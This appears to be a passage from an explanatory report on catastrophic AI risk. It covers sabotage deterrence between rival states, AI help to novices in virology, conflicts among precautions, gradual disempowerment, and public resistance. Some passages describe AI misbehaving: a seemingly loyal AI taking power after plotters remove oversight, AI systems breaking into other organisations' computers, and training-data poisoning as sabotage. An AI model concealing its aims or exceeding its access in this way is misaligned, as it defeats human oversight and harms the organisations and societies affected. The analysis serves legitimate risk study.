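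Foreign spies would also have to see what was happening inside a rival's data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that they could miss a real breakthrough or mistake normal work for one. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm each month would mean about a 45% chance of at least one in five years.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. States could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to identify, such as a rival's other industries, but that would be closer to ordinary blackmail.

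Even well-timed sabotage might only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI company could restore a damaged model from an earlier copy and move its work to other data centres. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but never stopped either. A delay may not deter a government that thinks the winner of the AI race will rule the world.

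Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a delay is still useful. A rival that had to protect its data centres would have less money for research, and one that rejected every warning would reveal its intentions. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid.

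Wildeford and Delaney point out that China would have to consider the same threat before launching a cyberattack on an American AI project. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

If AI companies were fully protected against spies and hackers, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as an escalation. They also say that many of their critics are really objecting to the race to superintelligence, which would frighten rivals with or without MAIM. They are right that the incentive for sabotage exists anyway, but that doesn't show that announcing the threat makes war less likely. The problems of detection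 suggest that announcing it could make a mistaken attack easier to justify.

MIRI would move the line much earlier, to manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time.

#### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

A preventive war makes sense only if the rival's lead would be permanent or overwhelming. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work in the 1990s made the problem of unenforceable promises central to the study of war, doubts that AI would provide such a lead. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

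Before nuclear weapons, a large, rich country could usually conquer a small, poor one that had no strong ally. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares pre-nuclear war to wrestling, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side shows how much risk of destruction it will accept. A country that became ten times richer through AI would be stronger, but it might still back down against a nuclear-armed government that accepts more risk because it is fighting for survival.

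To escape this situation, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly every weapon the rival used. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons in different places, and each has a 99% chance of being destroyed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is only 13%, and a single surviving weapon could kill millions. Nobody could test the plan beforehand. The rival could also add decoys, hide submarines in large lakes or smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities, for example by boat, which even a perfect missile defence would not stop.

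Fearon accepts that AI might do something unforeseen, such as controlling the minds of a country's leaders. But he thinks a useful discussion about policy is impossible if we assume AI can do anything physics allows. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with him about how much power to assume. They think a country with the only superintelligence might well undermine nuclear deterrence, because it could invent and deploy weapons faster than anyone could respond.

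Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons would soon be useless might attack while it still could. This makes the period before anyone has superintelligence especially dangerous, since nobody knows how close a rival is or what the first system will be able to do.

Sarah Kreps concludes that faster and more open progress might be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners on safety. Both effects are plausible, but Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as speed, and a fierce race gives each side more reason to keep its work secret.

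Past attacks on weapons programmes offer some evidence about how states might behave. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. No state has openly tried to destroy the weapons programme of a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. This makes covert sabotage between the United States and China more likely than missile strikes, though sabotage could still escalate.

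Other proposals try to make a rival's lead less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends making America's AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurances. In the example of states A and B, B's chance of winning would fall less if it had better defences, so it would have less reason to attack early.

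### The means of mass killing spread

Fearon is more worried about terrorists than about a war between great powers. Governments can deter one another, and they have to consider how to keep a disease from spreading to their own people. Neither constraint applies to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Fearon writes that if AI enabled anyone to make a deadly and highly infectious virus, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

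In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't un-invent a technology. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew this before physicists had worked out how to make them. If anyone could have made one from a few common materials, Bostrom argues, governments could hardly have banned all the materials, and some people would have destroyed cities.

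Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. At present, police can't reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack in secret, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and some people would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom calls this the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, so the hypothesis also covers catastrophes that fall short of extinction.

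The number of people who can make a weapon matters as much as how deadly it is. Suppose 10,000 people could make one, and each has a one in a million chance of using it in any year. The chance of an attack is then about 1% a year. If AI raises the number of people to a million and each person's chance of using the weapon stays the same, the chance of an attack rises to about 63% a year.

This danger is specific to the transition because defences may arrive after the threats they counter. A capable AI might design a virus in a few days, while fitting buildings with better air filters could take years. Once most buildings had filters and laboratories could produce vaccines within weeks, the same virus would do much less harm. The argument fails if defences spread first, or if there is no technology left to discover that would devastate civilization by default. Bostrom's urn thought experiment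 shows that such a discovery is possible, but gives no estimate of its likelihood.

#### A test with novices

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study in a laboratory near Boston. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, five tasks related to making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers who judged the results didn't know which group anyone belonged to.

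Before the study, the researchers chose completion of the three central tasks as the main measure. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, so AI made no detectable difference.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. 69% of them succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, although the gap could be due to chance. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely.

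The novices often couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. Models suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. The AI group requested supplies sooner but didn't request the right ones more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people who used AI came to think it was less helpful, while people who couldn't use it became more convinced it would have helped.

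The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks, but far fewer did in both groups. With so few successes, the study could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a study of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with laboratory training might also benefit more from AI than novices would, because they could recognise its mistakes.

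The models are also out of date. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The result is more reassuring about the systems of that summer because the models had no filters to block dangerous questions. But AI has improved greatly since then, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a leading model could do.

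The trial also made some things easier than they would be for a terrorist. The researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and didn't require them to combine the tasks into one project. A terrorist would also have to obtain equipment in secret, produce a weapon and spread it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed just over a dozen people.

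People who take the threat seriously reply that these obstacles matter much less for a contagious disease. Aum had to produce enough gas to poison each victim, but a virus would replicate on its own. An attacker would also need to succeed only once, while the trial measured how often beginners succeeded in eight weeks. On the evidence so far, AI did not enable novices to make viruses in 2025. Whether it will do so before defences are ready depends on how quickly its practical help improves, and the knowledge tests that AI companies often use don't measure this well.

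### When one precaution makes another danger worse

A government that feared only the spread of dangerous weapons could keep the most capable AI in a single, guarded project. It could also monitor everyone who might misuse biology. Bostrom discusses surveillance of the whole population as an extreme way to stabilise a vulnerable world. But whoever ran the project and the surveillance would have much of what they needed for a coup. Rival countries would also be unable to inspect the project, which might soon allow the government to dominate them.

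MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest almost the opposite to prevent a concentration of power. They want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, and access to the leading AI kept open to many groups. That would make it harder for one group to overpower the rest, but it would also give dangerous people more places to find or steal a capable model. Restricting only the most dangerous biological abilities, while sharing the others widely, would partly resolve the conflict between preventing a concentration of power and preventing misuse.

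| Precaution | Danger it reduces | Danger it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best AI in one secure project | Spread of weapons | Coup, preventive war |
| Share access to the best AI widely | Coup | Spread of weapons |
| Make AI obey its owner in everything | AI takeover | Coup |
| Protect AI projects against all sabotage | Theft of dangerous AI | Preventive war |
| Watch everyone closely | Spread of weapons | Coup |
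| Improve vaccines and air filters | Spread of weapons | Little or none |

People who fear an AI takeover want AI to obey people, but so does anyone plotting to use it in a coup. A successful coup that relied on AI would be evidence that the AI's makers had learned to control it. If AI refused some orders, a coup would be harder, but people would have to trust its judgement about which orders to refuse.

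A coup attempt could also lead to an AI takeover. Plotters would have to remove the officials who might expose them, but those same officials might have noticed that the AI the plotters were using had aims of its own. The plotters would then depend on a system that nobody else was checking. If the AI only seemed loyal, they would already have removed most of the obstacles to it taking power.

The dangers also differ in how well people could recover from them. If central control cut the chance of a devastating attack from 6% to 2% but raised the chance of a coup from 1% to 4%, the total risk would fall by one percentage point. Yet people might rebuild after the attack, while a group that had replaced its soldiers and officials with loyal AI might never have to give up power. Someone who cares mainly about the long run could reasonably reject central control, even though the total risk would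 then be higher.

Slowing the race to superintelligence might reduce several dangers at once. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to argue that the race raises the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. With less pressure to win, companies could test their systems for longer and armies could take more time to decide whom their AI should obey. But rivals would need to be able to verify that everyone was slowing down. If they couldn't, each side would spend longer wondering whether the other was about to win.

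## Could gradual change take power from people without anyone choosing it?

People could lose control of their societies even if they avoid an AI takeover, a coup, a great-power war and an engineered plague. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen without anyone planning it. Companies, governments and individuals replace people with AI one task at a time, because the AI is cheaper or better. Even if each AI does exactly what its owner wants, after enough of these replacements people can no longer influence what happens to them and have no way to regain that influence. Kulveit and his co-authors would count this as an existential catastrophe, and think it could end in extinction if people became unable to secure land, energy or food.

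### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions have never been able to run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

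A café sells coffee because its customers can pay, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work, the income would go to the AI's owners, and businesses would sell to whoever had the money. Employers would feel strong pressure to switch because they can copy an AI quickly, run it all night, and avoid many of the taxes and rules that come with an employee. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would leave employers with even less choice.

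People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while people's income only doubled. Their share of the economy would fall from 60% to 12%, and most businesses would be serving other customers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy, so necessities would become unaffordable even though entertainment cost almost nothing.

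Wages might not give much warning. In Kulveit and colleagues' simple model, wages rise while AI is taking over the first tasks, then collapse before AI can do every task. Rising wages early on would therefore fit both their argument and their critics'. British workers' pay stagnated in the early nineteenth century and later recovered, but employers still needed those workers.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruins its followers usually loses them, which limits the harm it can do. If AIs write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, ideas could spread without benefiting people. An early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, later models were trained on those posts, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other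 companies' systems. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because language models reproduce it easily.

AI may also compete for people's attention and affection. A chatbot never gets tired of listening, so some people will prefer it to their friends. Kulveit and colleagues don't think human culture would necessarily decline. They compare its possible future to that of Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce remarkable art today but have little influence over the countries around them.

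States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing armies. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, like the oil-rich governments mentioned earlier. It would also have less to fear from soldiers and officials who refuse orders.

Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. Slaveholders needed their slaves, and eastern European lords tightened serfdom when labour was valuable. People also keep some influence after they stop working. Pensioners do well in many democracies because they vote and because workers expect to grow old. Norway has stayed a democracy through more than half a century of oil wealth, although it was already democratic when it found the oil, and its government still taxes its citizens. These cases suggest that good institutions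 can last long after one of their supports weakens. They don't show what would happen if governments stopped needing people's taxes, work and military service at about the same time.

### How one loss speeds up another

These systems can keep one another in check. If companies stop needing workers, voters can make the government tax the companies and share the money. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can also spread from one system to another through the same connections. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both politicians and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in ways that help them replace more people.

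Solving a problem in one area can reduce people's power in another. If the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, people can afford food, but they rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If people let the government decide what AIs may say, as protection against manipulative content, they also give it more control over what they hear about the government.

A small link between two areas can make a large difference over time. Suppose people's influence over the economy and their influence over the state would each fall by 2% a year if the two were not linked. Suppose also that for each tenth of their influence people lose in one area, the yearly rate of loss in the other rises by one percentage point.

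| Years | Influence left without the link | Influence left with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 73% |
| 20 | 67% | 38% |
| 30 | 55% | 14% |

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they illustrate why the first decade might look manageable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking quantities such as the share of output that goes to AI, the proportion of major company decisions that AIs make, and how hard new laws are for a person to understand.

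Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI, requiring people to make critical decisions, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. But restrictions cost money. The more a company could gain by handing a decision to AI, the harder it will try to avoid the rule, and a country that enforced the rule might fall behind one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. People could therefore lose power through a series of individual choices, even if none of them would choose that outcome.

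### Small harms and a final shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another gradual route to catastrophe. On this view, AI causes many harms that a society could survive one at a time, but each leaves it less able to cope with the next. Eventually, an event it could once have handled causes a sudden, irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made it hard to know what to believe, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch nearly everyone. AI has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't organise a response because few people trust them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

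Gradual weakening can make a society more likely to collapse even if shocks don't become more common. Suppose a major shock, such as a cyberattack, has a 5% chance of happening each year. A healthy society with a 1% chance of collapsing when one happens would have about a 1.5% risk of collapse over 30 years. If weakening raised that 1% to 20%, the 30-year risk would be about 26%. An investigator would probably blame the cyberattack for the collapse, although most of the risk came from the earlier weakening.

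Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why survivors could never rebuild. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. To count as an existential catastrophe, the collapse in her example would have to destroy something irreplaceable or lead to a war that killed nearly everyone.

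*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats these two accounts as a single pathway, but they describe different failures. Kasirzadeh describes a society that stops working, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose control of society without any shock, even while it works extremely well, with fast growth, little crime and efficient public services.

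Preventing collapse and keeping people in charge require different precautions. Spare power stations and paper records would help a society survive the cyberattack Kasirzadeh describes, but would do almost nothing to keep its citizens in charge. An AI that ran the electricity grid, the police and the banks flawlessly might prevent such a collapse but hasten the citizens' loss of power.

### A model of skill and reliance

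Neither account says how the process would start for someone with an ordinary job. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, offer a mathematical model of one person who does many similar tasks and can give some of them to an AI. It has two variables. Skill, θ, measures how well the person works alone, from 0 to 1. Reliance, p, is the share of tasks that they give to the AI. They change over time as follows, where a is the AI's skill:

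dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, people learn from mistakes on the tasks they do themselves and lose skill on the tasks they hand over. Δ sets how quickly an unused skill fades. In the second, people rely on the AI more when it does better work than they do, and less when it does worse. κ sets how quickly they adjust. The terms in front of the square brackets keep both variables between 0 and 1.

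In Huang and Vishnoi's standard settings, a is 0.5, Δ is 2 and κ is 3. Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, both start with a skill of 0.5, so they are as good as the AI. Anna gives it 30% of her work and Ben gives it 36% of his. For Anna, the square bracket in the first equation is 0.7 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.05. Because this is positive, she improves. She is now better than the AI, so she gives it less work, gets more practice and improves further. For Ben, the bracket comes to −0.04. He gets slightly worse, so the AI starts to look better than he does and he gives it more work. In the long run, Anna reaches full skill and does all her work herself, while Ben loses all his skill and leaves everything to the AI.

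The feedback between skill and reliance causes this split. If Anna always delegated 30% of her work and Ben always delegated 36% of his, their skills would settle at about 0.54 and 0.47, wherever they started. When reliance can change, the model has two stable end states with a boundary between them. For someone with a skill of 0.5, the boundary is at delegating one-third of their work. The boundary is lower for people with less skill, so a beginner with a skill of 0.2 will end up like Ben if they delegate even a tenth of their work.

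Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI lowers the boundary for everyone. The table applies their formula to a person exactly as skilled as the AI.

| Skill of the AI and the person | Largest share the person can delegate without eventually losing their skill |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 5% |

In this model, a better AI doesn't change how fast people forget, but it compares favourably with them more often, so they delegate more and practise less. If the AI's skill were 0.7 instead of 0.5, Anna would start from the same place but also end up with no skill. As the AI's skill approaches 1, almost every starting point leads to this outcome.

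People have little reason to notice the danger at first, because someone who starts out worse than the AI can get better results by using it, possibly for a long time. But in the model, they always reach a point after which they would have done better without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar reversal in a field experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised maths with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better than other students during practice, but 17% worse when they had to work without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so the effect depended on how the students used the AI.

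The model exaggerates in some ways. Anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect, and Ben loses his skill completely, although he keeps part of it in another version where he learns something by reading the AI's answers. None of the standard settings come from data. Huang and Vishnoi mean the model to show what kinds of outcome are possible, and they explain how researchers could test whether people on either side of the boundary really diverge in skill.

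The model also measures only the quality of the work. Once Ben delegates everything, his results are as good as the AI's. If the AI is nearly perfect, he has lost very little by that standard. He has also lost the ability to manage without the AI or to tell when it is wrong, but showing that he would lose any power as a result requires a further argument.

### From one person to a society

For the model of Anna and Ben to explain path dependence in a whole society, people's choices have to influence other people's choices. An accident in Ben's first week might decide whether he keeps his skill, but across a million people who never affected one another, such accidents would mostly cancel out in the average.

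Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers several ways individual choices can lead to group outcomes. People may choose separately, they may copy those around them, or institutions may set standards for everyone. Hila argues that without communication or standards, choices that make sense for each person can trap the group in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off if they all changed but nobody gains by changing alone.

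Suppose ten analysts share reports that an AI has drafted. Checking a report takes 3 points of effort and gives every member of the team, including the checker, 1 point of benefit. If everyone checks one report, each gets 10 − 3 = 7 points. An analyst who stops checking while the others continue gets 9. If they all stop for that reason, they all get 0. A firm could solve the problem by requiring everyone to check, but only while its staff still know how to check.

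Time makes the problem worse for a society than for a person. A society is always replacing its experts with beginners, for whom the model's boundary is lowest. If their older colleagues already give most of the work to AI, beginners will probably do the same from the start. Ben could take lessons from Anna, but once the last people with a skill retire, nobody is left to teach it, and the society would have to work it out again from books or from the AI.

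Many people can lose a skill without losing power. Most people can't repair their own cars, but they can still vote out a government. The skills that matter most are probably those people need to supervise AI, such as a judge's ability to spot errors in an AI's legal reasoning. Keeping a skill doesn't guarantee influence either. England's hand weavers were still very good at weaving when they lost their living to power looms.

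### Would people put up with it?

In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines that they blamed for their poverty. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh leave out this sort of reaction and include only feedback that makes things worse. Feedback can also counteract a change. For example, unemployment might lead to protests, and protests to laws that slow automation.

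Jedlička thinks AI could divide societies into hostile camps. People whose income depends on AI companies might defend them, as might some people attached to AI companions. People who had lost their jobs or felt machines were running their lives might organise in opposition. Countries would also diverge, because Europe's labour protections, China's one-party state and America's technology companies would each shape how AI spreads. He therefore expects many possible futures instead of one steady decline.

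People's reactions also depend on what they think is happening. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Workers may blame AI for job losses that bad management caused, and their anger will still have political effects. Forecasts about society can also change it, unlike forecasts about ice cubes or planets. Marx's account of class conflict became part of that conflict once political movements adopted it.

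The criticism is right about what both accounts emphasize but overstates what they leave out. Kasirzadeh expects citizens to resist surveillance and allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolution, and propose laws to keep people in charge. But in both accounts resistance nearly always fails or provokes something worse, and cases where it has worked get little attention.

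Workers' resistance to new technology has sometimes succeeded. In 1830 English farm labourers began destroying threshing machines in the Swing Riots. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged them the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because farmers didn't bring the machines back on the old scale. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months. They won an agreement that lets them use AI if a studio consents but stops studios from forcing them to use it.

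Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that resistance works only while people have something to withhold. Suppose a strike costs a studio $10 million a week, and meeting the writers' demands would cost it $100 million. If the studio expects the strike to last more than ten weeks, it will save money by giving in. But if AI can do nine-tenths of the writing, the strike costs only $1 million a week, and the writers would have to hold out for almost two years. Similarly, a government that needs protesters' taxes and relies on their relatives in the police has reasons to compromise that an AI-run state might lack.

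The English cases fit this reply fairly well. Threshing machines saved farmers little when labour was cheap, so giving them up was easy. Power looms were worth much more to their owners, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. AI that could do most jobs would be more like the power loom, valuable to its owners and hard to give up.

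Resistance also needs a grievance. If people's incomes doubled while their share of the economy collapsed, many might feel no need to protest. A gradual loss also has no obvious moment when protest would start. Jedlička would answer that revolts often surprise even their participants, and he accepts that a long, quiet decline could come first. But if the decline lasted until governments and employers no longer needed people, a revolt might come too late to succeed.

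### A break caused by expectation

Whether people resist in time may therefore depend on whether they act before the harm arrives. Jedlička describes one way they might. Writers on AI often use "technological singularity" for a point at which AI begins to improve so fast that life changes beyond recognition. Jedlička defines a "social singularity" as a break in society caused by the expectation of such a point. People act as if the change were already under way, and their actions are strong enough to redirect how companies build AI, how people use it or how governments control it. The term doesn't cover ordinary protests or slow regulation.

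The social break could come first and might prevent the technological one. A warning that a reservoir will run dry by August can prove false because people hear it and use less water. Similarly, a forecast that AI will make people powerless could persuade them to stop it while they still have jobs, votes and soldiers on their side. This would answer the reply about bargaining power, because people would resist while they still had that power.

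Events up to the autumn of 2026 don't clearly amount to a social singularity. Jedlička points to hunger strikes against the development of more advanced AI, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and union campaigns for protection, but he accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The more significant sign came in the September debate on the pace of development, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators into their companies. That promise might change how they develop AI, but it was partly a response to harm that had already happened, because their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers over the summer. The companies also made the promise without a public movement forcing them to act.

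Expectations have also sped up AI development. Investors, companies and governments in the United States and China have put enormous resources into AI because they expect advanced AI to bring wealth and military power. Jedlička's definition of a social singularity covers this kind of acceleration as well as slowdowns, which makes the idea harder to test. If either a boom or a ban could count, someone needs to say beforehand how large a change in direction would qualify.

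A social break wouldn't necessarily leave people with more power. Jedlička notes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. A government that had just relied on reluctant police officers to put down an anti-AI movement would have a new reason to replace those officers with machines.
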